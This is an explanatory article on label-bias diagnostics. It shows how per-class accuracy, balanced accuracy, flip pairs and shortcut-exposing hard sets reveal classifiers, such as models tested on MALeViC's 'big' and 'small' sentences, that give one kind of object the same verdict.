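# Label-bias diagnostics: using accuracy by class to find a model that gives one kind of object the same verdict

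## What one accuracy figure hides in a true-or-false test

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a small number of answers. Label-bias diagnostics test whether it gives the same answer to nearly every input, or to nearly every input of one kind, whatever the evidence. A classifier can do this and still have respectable overall accuracy, so researchers compute accuracy separately for each kind of test item and compare the results. They do this with language models, models that interpret images, and models that grade the output of other models.

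Sentence verification is a simple setting for the method. The model receives a situation, which may be a picture, a short text or a plain fact, and answers "true" or "false" to a sentence about it. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built a set of such tests around the words "big" and "small". Each picture contains five to nine coloured shapes on a black background, and the sentence might be "The white rectangle is a big rectangle". The same rectangle can be big in one picture and small in another, so the model has to identify the other rectangles (the reference set) and compare the white one with them. One model that Pezzelle and Fernández trained scored 49% on a hard version of this test, about what guessing would give, while calling most objects small.

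### The terms

A sentence's truth value is the correct verdict on it, true or false. A sentence type combines the word under test with a truth value, so a test of "big" and "small" has four types: "big, true", "big, false", "small, true" and "small, false". The object category is the kind of thing the sentence is about, which can be a shape, such as circles, or a property the object really has, such as being big. A cell contains all the items that share one sentence type and one object category, such as all the true sentences that call a circle big. Testers with enough items can use smaller cells. Pezzelle and Fernández also separated items by colour, which gave them 80 combinations of shape, colour, adjective and truth value, with 250 items in each.

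Per-class accuracy is the share of correct answers within one class of items, which may be a single cell or several cells combined. The true-rate (or yes-rate) is the share of items to which the model answers "true" (or "yes"), whether or not that is correct. Training can raise this rate. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) further trained the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about images, leaving out those on spatial relations. The model then answered "true" too often on a separate set of true-or-false statements, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points.

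Label bias is a model's systematic leaning towards one answer, either for all items or for one category of object. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) uses the term this way for language models that favour a certain answer regardless of the input. A model can also lean towards one judgement about the objects, such as "small", without leaning towards "true" or "false". If it treats every object as small, it will answer "true" to sentences with "small" and "false" to sentences with "big". When the two adjectives are equally common, it answers "true" exactly half the time, and the bias stays hidden until someone separates the big objects from the small ones.

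Elsewhere "label bias" often means a fault in the data. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that an annotator biased against certain groups has overwritten some of the examples' true labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the term for labelling errors that differ systematically between groups, as opposed to random noise. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) imitates the fault by switching some of one group's positive labels to negative before training.

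The two senses are easy to confuse because a faulty answer key can make a sound model look biased. If an annotator has marked many big objects as small, a model that judges those objects correctly will seem to lean towards "big". This is less of a worry with computer-drawn pictures, where a program works out the correct answer from the areas of the shapes.

### From the confusion matrix to a single figure

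A confusion matrix sets the correct answers against the model's answers, with a row for each actual class and a column for each answer. For a model that sorts objects by size it looks like this:

| | Model answers "small" | Model answers "big" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object is small | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) | P |
| Object is big | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) | N |

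"Small" is the positive answer here, but "big" would work as well. In these names, "true" means only that the model was right, whatever the truth value of the sentence.

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, (TP + TN) / (P + N). The accuracy on small objects is TP / P, and the accuracy on big objects is TN / N. A little rearranging puts these two inside the overall figure:

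accuracy = (TP / P) × P / (P + N) + (TN / N) × N / (P + N)

Each per-class accuracy counts in proportion to the size of its class. The derivation is a standard one; it appears, for example, in an appendix to *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a medical paper on when premature babies can come off a ventilator. It holds for any number of cells. If cell *i* has nᵢ items and the model gets a share aᵢ of them right, then

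accuracy = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + nₖaₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Whoever assembles the test decides the n's, and so decides how much each kind of mistake costs.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 objects are small and 20 are big. One model answers "small" every time. Another gives answers that depend on each object's size, and is right 80% of the time for both sizes. Both models have an overall accuracy of 80%, although the first gets every big object wrong.

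| | Always answers "small" | Right 80% of the time on both sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on small objects | 80 of 80 (100%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Correct on big objects | 0 of 20 (0%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the plain average of the per-class accuracies, so a class of 20 counts as much as a class of 80. This removes the advantage the first model got from the unequal class sizes in the test.

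In a true-or-false version of the example, the two models have the same accuracy and the same true-rate, so only the cells show how they differ. Each object gets two sentences, one calling it big and one calling it small. Both models get 160 of the 200 items right. Both also answer "true" exactly 100 times, because for each object they accept one size and reject the other.

The column totals of the matrix, which show how often the model gives each answer, are unsafe evidence of a leaning when the classes differ in size. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) treats bias as a mismatch between the number of positive answers a model gives and the number of actual positives, and notes that this is independent of whether the individual answers are correct. The model that always answers "small" does so 100 times where 80 would be right, a ratio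 of 1.25. The even-handed model answers "small" 68 times (64 correctly and 4 wrongly), a ratio of 0.85, because it misjudges 16 of the 80 small objects but only 4 of the 20 large ones. That shortfall matters in itself to Cunningham and Delany, who study whether minority groups get too few favourable predictions. But it doesn't show that the model leans towards "large". With 50 objects of each size, the same model would answer "small" 50 times, and the mismatch would disappear.

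### Unequal classes in real tests

Real tests can be much more lopsided than 80 to 20. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) draws on a collection of contract clauses in which about 97% of the answers are "no". A model that always answers "no" would be right about 97% of the time without distinguishing one clause from another, so the researchers made the classes equal before using the data. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar problem in a well-known dataset of questions about images, where answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question was right 68% of the time. A neural network given only the question, without the image, was right more than 78% of the time.

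The tester can correct for this by making the classes equal in size, or by leaving them as they are and reporting balanced accuracy. Both remedies give the same score to a model that always gives one answer. When the classes are equal, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same, as *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) shows for any number of classes. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy* that equal classes are often impractical because rare behaviour is expensive to collect and cutting down the common class throws away labels that someone has paid for.

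The choice of weights also changes the scores of models that don't give every question the same answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 language models whether one statement follows from another, for example whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Their set has more valid inferences than invalid ones. The strong models' scores fall by up to about nine points when the four combinations of inference (valid or invalid) and question (plain or negated) get equal weight.

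### What a score of 50% leaves open

On a balanced true-or-false test, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, which is also the expected score for random guessing. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two because, with equal classes, it is the average of the two per-class accuracies, and any pair that adds up to 100% gives the same score.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It asked people and models to judge whether two people in a 20-second clip of conversation already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. Some judges worked from a transcript and some from the sound.

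| | Overall accuracy | Familiar pairs correct | Strangers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral, from audio | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral, from text | 50.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Individual people, from text | 49.9% | 54.6% | 45.3% |

Voxtral answered "familiar" for every pair. The people also did no better than chance, but they divided their answers fairly evenly. The percentages are rough because each class has only 48 pairs, but sampling error could not explain the gap between the first and last rows.

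The language models in the study by Hasan and colleagues differ in the same way. Qwen3:0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8%. It was correct on 99.7% of the plain questions and 87.8% of the negated ones when the right answer was "yes", but on only 3.0% and 16.0% when the right answer was "no". Llama3.1:8B scored 46.3%, counting its unusable replies as errors, and its accuracy was between 43% and 55% in all four groups of questions. So the model with the higher score was the one that mostly said "yes". To expose this, Hasan and colleagues also report the lower of a model's accuracies on "yes" and "no" items, which they call the competence floor. The floor is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. Only 9 of the 29 models were above 0.5. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the result may not hold for the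 same models when they reason at length.

Readers can work out a model's accuracy on each class of a balanced two-answer test if they know its overall accuracy and how often it gave each answer. Its accuracy on items where the favoured answer is correct equals the overall accuracy plus the amount by which its use of that answer exceeds 50%. Its accuracy on the other items equals the overall accuracy minus the same amount. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) report in *RBCorr* that the base version of Llama3.1-8B got 59.0%, slightly better than chance, on a balanced set of simple reading-comprehension questions, and that its answers were 0.410 away from an even split on their measure of bias. With two options, this means that it gave one answer about 91% of the time, or 41 points above 50%. Its accuracy must therefore have been about 100% on items where that answer was correct and about 18% on the rest.

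Such gaps were common in language models a few years ago. Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks and measured how widely accuracy varied between classes, as a proportion of overall accuracy. The value was 0.6 or more when the prompt contained two worked examples or none. On a balanced two-answer test with 60% overall accuracy, a value of 0.6 would mean accuracy of 96% on one class and 24% on the other. They also point out that a fix can raise accuracy but leave much of the bias in place, or remove most of the bias but hardly change accuracy. Someone who tracks only overall accuracy could miss either outcome.

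### The two questions behind a breakdown

People break accuracy down by class for two reasons: to find out whether the model leans towards an answer, and to find out whether it has learned the concept the test is about. The answers do not always go together. When Bhatt and Ivanova adjusted the scores of Llama3.1-8B to cancel its average preference, its accuracy on the reading questions rose by 28.9 points, to about 88%. It had a severe leaning and could still tell most of the items apart. (Signal detection theory has separate measures for these two things, the criterion for the leaning and discriminability for the ability.)

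*An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) reports a test that asked whether some object was in a picture, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. The image model that won a 2016 competition was right on 86.3% of the "yes" items and 11.2% of the "no" items, an average of about 49%. After training on data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the same design reached 95% and 92%. The first result accurately described that trained model, but it did not show that the design was incapable of the task.

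Similar accuracy on both classes does not prove that a model has the concept. Llama3.1:8B showed no marked leaning toward either answer in the test of inferences, but its answers had little connection with the questions. High accuracy on both classes is better evidence, but a model may achieve it with a rule that happens to agree with the intended one on most items. In the test of "big" and "small", a model might compare the white rectangle with every shape in the picture instead of only the other rectangles, and still get many answers right. To detect this, the test must include pictures in which the two comparisons give different answers.

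## Building a test set that can expose the bias

A breakdown by class shows only the differences that the test items contain. If nearly every big object in a test is also the biggest in its picture, no breakdown can distinguish a model that has learned "big" from one that has learned "biggest". Before running a model, testers therefore decide what the concept consists of, list the wrong rules that a model might use instead, and include items on which those rules give the wrong answer. Pezzelle and Fernández did this for "big" and "small" in MALeViC, a set of four datasets in which a program drew every picture and worked out every answer.

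### The parts of the concept

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61% treated the ability being tested as a combination of several abilities. It advises benchmark designers to measure each component separately.

Applying a size word takes a reference set and a threshold as well as a measurement of the object. Some of the evidence comes from children. *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition* (Barner and Snedeker, 2008) tested 80 four-year-olds with made-up objects called "pimwits", so that no child could have heard an adult call one tall. Sixteen of the children saw nine pink cylinders with faces, from 1 to 9 inches high, and put the tall ones in a red circle. On average, the shortest pimwit they chose as tall was 7.2 inches high. This cut-off was clearly not a fixed height, since it fell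 to 5.4 inches when the experimenters added four short pimwits for another group, and rose to 8.4 inches with four extra tall ones.

The experimenters again added four short objects for two more groups of children, but painted them silver. One group heard the silver objects called "tulvers", and its cut-off for a tall pimwit was 6.9 inches, close to the original figure. The other group heard them called pimwits, and its cut-off was 5.7 inches. So the children judged whether an object was tall by comparing it only with objects that shared its name.

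All 80 children called the tallest object tall, but 21 did not call the shortest one short. Children can evidently master one word of a pair before the other. A model might too, which is a good reason to give "big" and "small" separate cells.

MALeViC builds up to the full concept in four tasks, with one dataset for each:

| Task | Shapes in the picture | Example sentence | What the model must do |
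|---|---|---|---|
| SUP₁ | One kind | The yellow triangle is the biggest triangle | Find the object and compare its size with the others |
| POS₁ | One kind | The white square is a small square | Also apply a threshold |
| POS | Several kinds | The red circle is a big object | Apply the threshold across different shapes |
| SET+POS | Several kinds | The white rectangle is a big rectangle | Also restrict the comparison to one shape |

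The easier tasks help locate a failure. The model that called most objects small on the hard version of SET+POS had got 94% of the POS items right, so it could measure areas and apply a threshold. It started failing when it had to restrict the comparison to one shape.

### Where "big" begins

The program needs an exact rule for the correct answers. Pezzelle and Fernández used this one:

T = Max − k(Max − Min)

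Max and Min are the largest and smallest sizes in the reference set, and k is the share of the range between them that counts as big. An object is big if its size is at least the threshold T = Max − k(Max − Min), and small otherwise.

Suppose a picture contains rectangles of sizes 40, 60, 90 and 110, and k is 0.29. (MALeViC uses ten areas, labelled 30 to 120 in steps of ten.) The threshold for rectangles is

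T = 110 − 0.29 × (110 − 40) = 89.7

so the rectangle of size 90 is big. If the picture also has a circle of size 30 and a triangle of size 120, a model that wrongly compares the rectangle with every shape gets a different threshold:

T = 120 − 0.29 × (120 − 30) = 93.9

The same rectangle is small by this standard, so the model will answer "false" to a true sentence. A model that has learned "biggest" will make the same mistake, because the rectangle of 110 is larger.

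The 90 rectangle in this example passes the threshold by only 0.3, and in MALeViC it would not always pass. Speakers differ over where "big" begins, so Pezzelle and Fernández drew a new k for each picture from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.066. About 95% of the values lie between 0.16 and 0.42. With rectangles of 40, 60, 90 and 110, the 90 would count as big in about 53% of pictures, compared with about 97% if the largest were 100 instead of 110. Because of borderline cases like these, even a model that applied k = 0.29 perfectly would score about 97% on the three tasks that use the threshold.

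The formula and the 0.29 come from *How Tall Is Tall?* (Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues, 2009), which asked adults to pick out the "tall" items in many arrays and compared their choices with several mathematical rules. The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence that people use some threshold. A model that sorts the items into clusters by height fitted the adults' choices about as well, and Schmidt and colleagues left "big" and "small" to future work. The formula also fits the children poorly. Adding the four short pimwits lowers its threshold from 6.7 to 6.5 inches, whereas the children's cut-off fell by almost 2 inches. The children also typically left the middle-sized pimwits out of both groups, while in MALeViC everything that isn't big is small.

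A model trained on MALeViC can learn these conventions from the examples. A language model without that training might reasonably set the threshold for "big" at the middle of the range (k = 0.5). The table would then show a leaning towards "big", even though the only difference is that the model and the answer key use different thresholds.

### Shortcut rules

A shortcut rule is an unintended rule that gives the right answer on many test items. A tester can compare such rules on paper before running any model. In the four invented pictures below, the sentence is about one rectangle, and the sizes of all the shapes together run from 30 to 120.

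| Rule | A: 90, with rectangles of 40, 60 and 110 | B: 90, with rectangles of 60 and 120 | C: 80, with rectangles of 40 and 60 | D: 100, with rectangles of 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule (k = 0.29) | big | small | big | big |
| Threshold over the whole picture | small | small | small | big |
| Only the biggest rectangle is big | small | small | big | big |
| Anything over 75 is big | big | big | big | big |
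| Everything is small | small | small | small | small |

No two rows are the same, so a model that consistently followed one of these rules could be identified from its answers to all four pictures. No single picture would be enough. D cannot detect three of the four wrong rules. A detects three but cannot distinguish between them, because all three label the rectangle small, and it misses the fixed cut-off, which only B detects.

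A model may use a rule that isn't on the list of candidates because nobody has thought of it. Research on people can suggest rules to add. For example, Pezzelle and Fernández took "only the biggest is big" from an old proposal that young children first use words like "big" as if they meant "biggest".

### Cells and balance

The sentences in MALeViC follow the template "The *colour* *shape* is a *size* *shape*", with "biggest" or "smallest" as the size word in SUP₁. For each true sentence, the program makes a false one by swapping the adjective, so the wording gives no clue to whether a sentence is true. For example, "The white rectangle is a big rectangle" becomes "The white rectangle is a small rectangle".

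Every dataset has 20,000 items, 250 for each of the 80 combinations of shape, colour, adjective and truth value. Half of the sentences are therefore true, and half are about big objects, because "big, true" and "small, false" sentences are about big objects and the other two types are about small ones. A model that treats every object as small gains no advantage from this balanced set. An unbalanced sample would have favoured it, because "big" covers only about the top 29% of the range and most objects in a random picture are small.

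The datasets are not balanced by area. An object of any area from 40 to 110 can count as big or small depending on the picture, but objects with larger areas are more likely to count as big, so a fixed area cut-off would do better than chance. Testers who suspect a model of using such a cut-off should balance the areas as well, or report accuracy separately for each area.

Every extra division leaves fewer items in each cell. Pezzelle and Fernández tested on 2,000 items from each dataset, or 25 for each combination. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars, which assume a large sample, are too narrow for cells of this size. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations. If a model gets 25 out of 25 right, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, one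 of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 87% to 100%.

For a cell in which the model gets 60% of the items right, the Wilson intervals are:

| Items separated by | Cells | Items per cell | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2,000 | 58% to 62% |
| Adjective and truth value | 4 | 500 | 56% to 64% |
| Adjective, truth value and shape | 16 | 125 | 51% to 68% |
| Adjective, truth value, shape and colour | 80 | 25 | 41% to 77% |

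When a test set is split into 80 cells, a score of 60% in one cell could come from guessing. The practical solution is to balance the items across all the cells but report accuracy for larger groups. Pezzelle and Fernández balanced colour so that it could not distort the results, then plotted accuracy only by shape and sentence type.

### Hard sets

MALeViC's program writes a sentence about an object only if colour and shape together identify that object and its size is between 40 and 110, because an object of size 30 would be small in any picture and one of size 120 would always be big. In SET+POS, the picture must also contain at least three objects of the same shape, and the object in the sentence may not be the biggest or smallest in the picture. Without that last condition, a model could sometimes answer correctly by looking for the biggest and smallest objects and ignoring shape.

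These conditions leave some shortcuts open. An object can be the biggest rectangle without being the biggest object, as in pictures C and D. A rule that checks only for the biggest and smallest rectangles would get 92% of SET+POS right. So Pezzelle and Fernández made two hard sets of 2,000 items each. A hard set contains only items on which a named shortcut rule does no better than chance. POS-hard has no sentences about the biggest or smallest object in the picture. SET+POS-hard has none about the biggest or smallest object of its shape, so it could include pictures like A and B but not C or D.

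On SET+POS-hard, a model that calls only the biggest rectangle big will call every rectangle in the sentences small. Half of them are big, so it scores 50%. A model that calls everything small would give the same answers. To tell them apart, the tester also needs results from the ordinary set, where only the first model gets the biggest rectangles right.

Leaving out the extremes also makes the test harder for a model that has learned the intended rule. A larger share of the remaining objects are close to the threshold, so the score for perfect use of k = 0.29 falls from about 97% on POS to about 92% on POS-hard. A drop of a few points on a hard set is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

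Testers can sometimes get a similar split by sorting the items in an existing benchmark. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, suspected that models that interpret images judge an object's distance by its height in the picture, since distant things usually appear higher in photographs. They sorted the distance questions in two benchmarks by whether this rule gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the rule was right for 976 questions and wrong for 129, and 101 were too close to classify. The other benchmark had only 65 questions on which the rule was wrong. Sorting takes little work, but it tends to leave the fewest items in the groups where the tester most needs them.

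### Flip pairs

A flip pair is two items that differ in one factor, so that the correct answer reverses. For example, two sentences about the same picture could be identical except that one says "big" and the other says "small". Flip pairs are similar to the contrast sets that *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed for language tests. Experts made small changes to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly.

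Scoring by pairs separates two models that have the same accuracy on single items. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the items right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets half of the items right, but it gets a quarter of the pairs.

Swapping the adjective will not catch a model that treats every object as small. The model gets both sentences right when the object is small and both wrong when it is big, so it scores 50% of the pairs. To catch it, the tester has to keep the rectangle and the sentence the same and change the other rectangles. Pictures A and B do this. The white rectangle has size 90 in both, but "The white rectangle is a big rectangle" is true in A and false in B. A model that treats everything as small answers "false" both times and gets no credit. A model that uses a fixed cut-off also fails, since it gives the same answer for every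 rectangle of size 90.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) used flip pairs to separate errors in reading a board from errors in applying a rule. It tested 14 models on finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe, and asked who had won or lost. The prompt gave either the standard rule or its reverse, under which three in a row loses. Average accuracy was 67.1% with the standard rule and 52.5% with the reversed one. Errors in reading the board cannot explain this gap, because the boards were the same under both rules. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with invented words reduced the gap to about 2 points, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the familiar meanings of those words.

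A tester can also vary two things and include every combination. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of four questions that pair each of two tools with each of two situations.

Writing flip pairs by hand takes work. Gardner and colleagues estimate about a person-week for 1,000 items on many of the tests they studied. They recommend writing the changes without checking them against a model, because otherwise the set will reflect that model's weaknesses. The two items in a pair share most of their content, so their results are not independent, and error bars that assume they are can be misleading.

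### What drawn scenes leave out

A program that draws the pictures can supply as many items as each cell needs, but coloured shapes, unlike real objects, have no usual size. People know roughly how big dogs are, so they can call one small without seeing another. Pezzelle and Fernández deliberately left this knowledge out because it would have made failures harder to interpret, and planned to move to natural images later. Their test therefore can't reveal a model that calls every mouse small, even a mouse much bigger than the others in the photograph.

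Min and colleagues tested models on photographs, which contain several clues to distance at once, such as height in the picture, apparent size and which object hides the other. To separate height from the other clues, they also drew scenes inside a tunnel, where an object can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling at any distance. They kept two objects at fixed distances and moved each through 16 positions around the tunnel. In both settings, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better when the higher object was farther away. On the photographs in EmbSpatial-Bench, it answered 55% of these questions correctly, compared with 33% when the higher object was nearer. In the tunnel, the average probability it gave to the correct answer was 0.78 when the higher object was farther and 0.36 when it was nearer. The other clues in photographs cannot explain the bias in the tunnel, and the results on photographs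 show that the bias is not limited to artificial scenes.

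## Reading the table: a model that calls most objects small

Pezzelle and Fernández trained three kinds of neural network on MALeViC. All three receive the same numerical features of the picture from a standard image network. CNN+LSTM adds an encoding of the sentence and passes everything to a classifier. The stacked-attention model uses the sentence to give some parts of the picture more weight than others, in two rounds. FiLM uses the sentence to rescale the picture's features in four successive steps. Their average accuracies over three training runs were:

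| Test | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUP₁ | 80.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| POS₁ | 54.6% | 93.1% | 85.5% |
| POS | 54.9% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| POS-hard | 53.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| SET+POS | 55.1% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| SET+POS-hard | 46.2% | 47.8% | 65.1% |

SET+POS requires a model to compare an object only with others of its shape. The stacked-attention model's accuracy fell 30 points between this test and its hard version, which leaves out the biggest and smallest objects. Leaving them out makes any test somewhat harder, but the same design lost less than 8 points between POS and POS-hard. Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that the model's 77.5% accuracy on SET+POS came from shortcuts, though they could not fully explain which ones. FiLM lost 23 points between SET+POS and its hard version but stayed above chance.

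An average of 47.8% could come from guessing or from a bias toward one label. To investigate, Pezzelle and Fernández took the best run of each design on SET+POS-hard (49% for stacked attention and 73% for FiLM) and plotted its accuracy for every combination of four shapes and four sentence types. The stacked-attention model did well on "small, true" and "big, false" sentences, which are about small objects. It scored below 50% on "big, true" and "small, false" sentences, which are about big objects.

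### Working out the cells

Pezzelle and Fernández plotted the cells without printing their values, but two figures in the text are enough to estimate them. These are the overall accuracy of 49% and a figure of 73%, which they loosely describe as the share of cases where the answer is "false for big objects and true for small objects". The reading that fits the plot is that the model answers "false" to sentences with "big" and "true" to sentences with "small", which means it judges the object to be small in 73% of all cases. Read literally, the description would mean that the model rejects most sentences about big objects, including the false ones that call them small. It would then do well on "small, false" sentences, but the plot shows below-chance accuracy there.

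The rest is a calculation. Let *s* be the share of small objects that the model calls small, and *b* the share of big objects that it calls small. Half of the objects are small, so

(s + b) / 2 = 0.73

(s + (1 − b)) / 2 = 0.49

Adding the two equations gives *s* + 0.5 = 1.22, so *s* is 0.72 and *b* is 0.74. The model therefore calls about 72% of the small objects and about 74% of the big ones small. Both published figures are rounded, so each result could be off by a point. If the 73% was meant to apply to big and small objects separately, *s* and *b* would both be 0.73, which makes no practical difference.

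On its own, 72% accuracy on small objects looks like a moderate skill. But the model calls big objects small just as often, so its verdict carries no information about the object's size. A program that ignored the picture and answered "small" at random 73% of the time would get 73% of the small objects right and 27% of the big ones. The stacked-attention model got 72% and 26%. (In the terms of signal detection theory, it has a discriminability near zero and a criterion that favours "small".)

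### Why the totals hide the leaning

Splitting the result by sentence type takes one more assumption, that the model leans towards "small" equally under both adjectives. The cells would then be:

| | True sentences | False sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "big" | 26% | 72% | 49% |
| Sentences with "small" | 72% | 26% | 49% |
| Both | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Accuracy is 49% for both true and false sentences, and also 49% for both "big" and "small" sentences. The model's overall true-rate is 50%, as it should be on this test. Accuracy shows the model's leaning toward "small" only when the tester splits it by both adjective and truth value, because both are needed to tell whether the object is big. The true-rate shows the leaning when split by adjective alone. It is 73% for sentences with "small" and 27% for sentences with "big", although half of the sentences of each kind are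 true.

The leaning can also be expressed as the ratio of predicted to actual cases, which Cunningham and Delany use. The model gives the verdict "small" in 73% of cases and 50% of the objects are small, so the ratio is 1.46. For "big" it is 0.54. The ratio for the answer "true" is 1.00, so the ratio shows the leaning only if the tester calculates it for the judgement about the object.

When the classes are unequal, a model that is equally accurate on both gives the rarer answer too often, so a ratio below 1 for the rarer class is strong evidence of a leaning. One of Cunningham and Delany's examples concerns predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. In their data 11% of the women do, but a deliberately simple model with 85% overall accuracy predicted it for only 6%, a ratio of about 0.55. A model that was right about 85% of the women in each income class would have predicted a high income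 for about 23% of them:

0.11 × 0.85 + 0.89 × 0.15 = 0.227

The simple model must also have missed at least 45% of the high-earning women, because 11 in every 100 women had a high income and it predicted one for only 6 in every 100.

### Big objects are closer to the threshold

FiLM's best run got 73% of SET+POS-hard right, which happens to match the share of objects that the stacked-attention model called small. FiLM's accuracy was more even across sentence types, but it also did worse on big objects. Pezzelle and Fernández attribute this to those items being harder, because big objects tend to be closer to the threshold.

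The formula for the threshold explains why. With k = 0.29, only objects in the top 29% of the range count as big. Among rectangles of sizes 40, 60, 90 and 110, the 90 is above the threshold by less than 1% of the range, while the 60 is below it by 42%. The hard set narrows the band for big objects further by leaving out the biggest object of the shape. Sizes go up in steps of ten and the range is at most 90, so every other object is at least 11% of the range below the top. A big object in the hard set can therefore be at most 18% of the range above the threshold, while a small one can be as much as 60% below it.

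Objects near the threshold are harder because a small error in measuring their size, or a small change in k from one picture to the next, changes the verdict. On POS-hard, a model that always used k = 0.29 would score about 92%. If all its mistakes were on big objects, it would get 100% of the small objects right and 84% of the big ones. Some gap between the two accuracies is therefore normal even for a model that has learned the rule.

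To support their explanation, Pezzelle and Fernández plotted FiLM's right and wrong answers by the object's distance from the threshold, in bins of 0.1 up to 0.8. Most of the errors were close to the threshold, and 83% of those in the two nearest bins were on big objects.

The plot fits the explanation, but it does not rule out that FiLM is also biased towards "small". Most big objects in the hard set are close to the threshold, so a model that called too many of them small would also make most of its mistakes near it. Comparing big and small objects at the same distance from the threshold would be a better check. If FiLM misjudged 40% of each at a distance of 0.1, distance would account for the gap. If it misjudged 50% of the big objects and 20% of the small ones, it would also be biased towards "small". Pezzelle and Fernández do not report these error rates.

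Difficulty can't explain the stacked-attention model's result in the same way. A model that can't distinguish objects above the threshold from those below it should be right about half the time, but this one classified only 26% of the big objects correctly. Disagreement over where the threshold lies could push accuracy below 50% for objects at the border, but the POS-hard figures suggest that it affects a small share of them.

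Many breakdowns of accuracy are hard to interpret because the groups differ in make-up. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends controlling for such differences, for example by reweighting the items, before drawing conclusions from accuracy by subgroup. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe a skin cancer model whose accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. When they measured how well the model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, which does not depend on how common each is, they found no significant differences. In a test of "big" and "small", accuracy could differ between circles and squares for the same reason if a larger share of the circles were big.

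### How large a gap has to be

Each of the 16 cells in the plot has 125 items. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 9 points for 125 items and an accuracy of 50%. The *n* here is the number of items in the cell. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts of which 300 contain the thing that a classifier is looking for. If it finds 88% of them, the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, and this depends only on the 300. With 30 such texts it would be 71.9% to 95.5%.

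The formula for the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 34% for a cell in which the model gets 26% of 125 items right, so one cell of this size is enough to show that accuracy is below 50%.

The margin for a difference between two cells is larger, because both accuracies are uncertain. The two errors partly cancel, however, so it is about 1.4 times the margin for one cell and not twice as large. Two intervals can overlap slightly even though the difference is significant. At an accuracy of 50%, the margins are:

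| Items grouped by | Items in each group | Margin for one group | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and sentence type | 125 | 8.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Sentence type | 500 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Actual size (big or small) | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

The stacked-attention model's accuracies on small and big objects differ by about 46 points, far more than any of these margins. The shares of small and big objects that it calls small differ by 2 points, well within the margins, so there is no evidence that it tends to get sizes backwards.

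Pooling cells reduces the margin of error, but it helps only if the pooled cells share the suspected bias. Pooling the four shapes keeps the bias towards "small" visible. Pooling "big, true" with "big, false" sentences would produce two large groups with 49% accuracy each, and a precise estimate that their accuracy does not differ.

### Testing many cells

If a model is only guessing and the cells are independent, a tester who checks 16 cells against 50%, each at the 5% level, has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. In simulations for *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026), the chance of at least one false alarm rose from 8.7% to 24.2% as the number of regions increased. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, kept that chance between 3.8% and 6.0%. For 16 cells of 125 items, the correction widens the margin for each cell from 8.8 to 13.2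 percentage points.

Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. It detects at least as many real gaps as Bonferroni, with the same protection against false alarms. In the simulations the gain was at most one percentage point, so the choice between them matters much less than making some correction.

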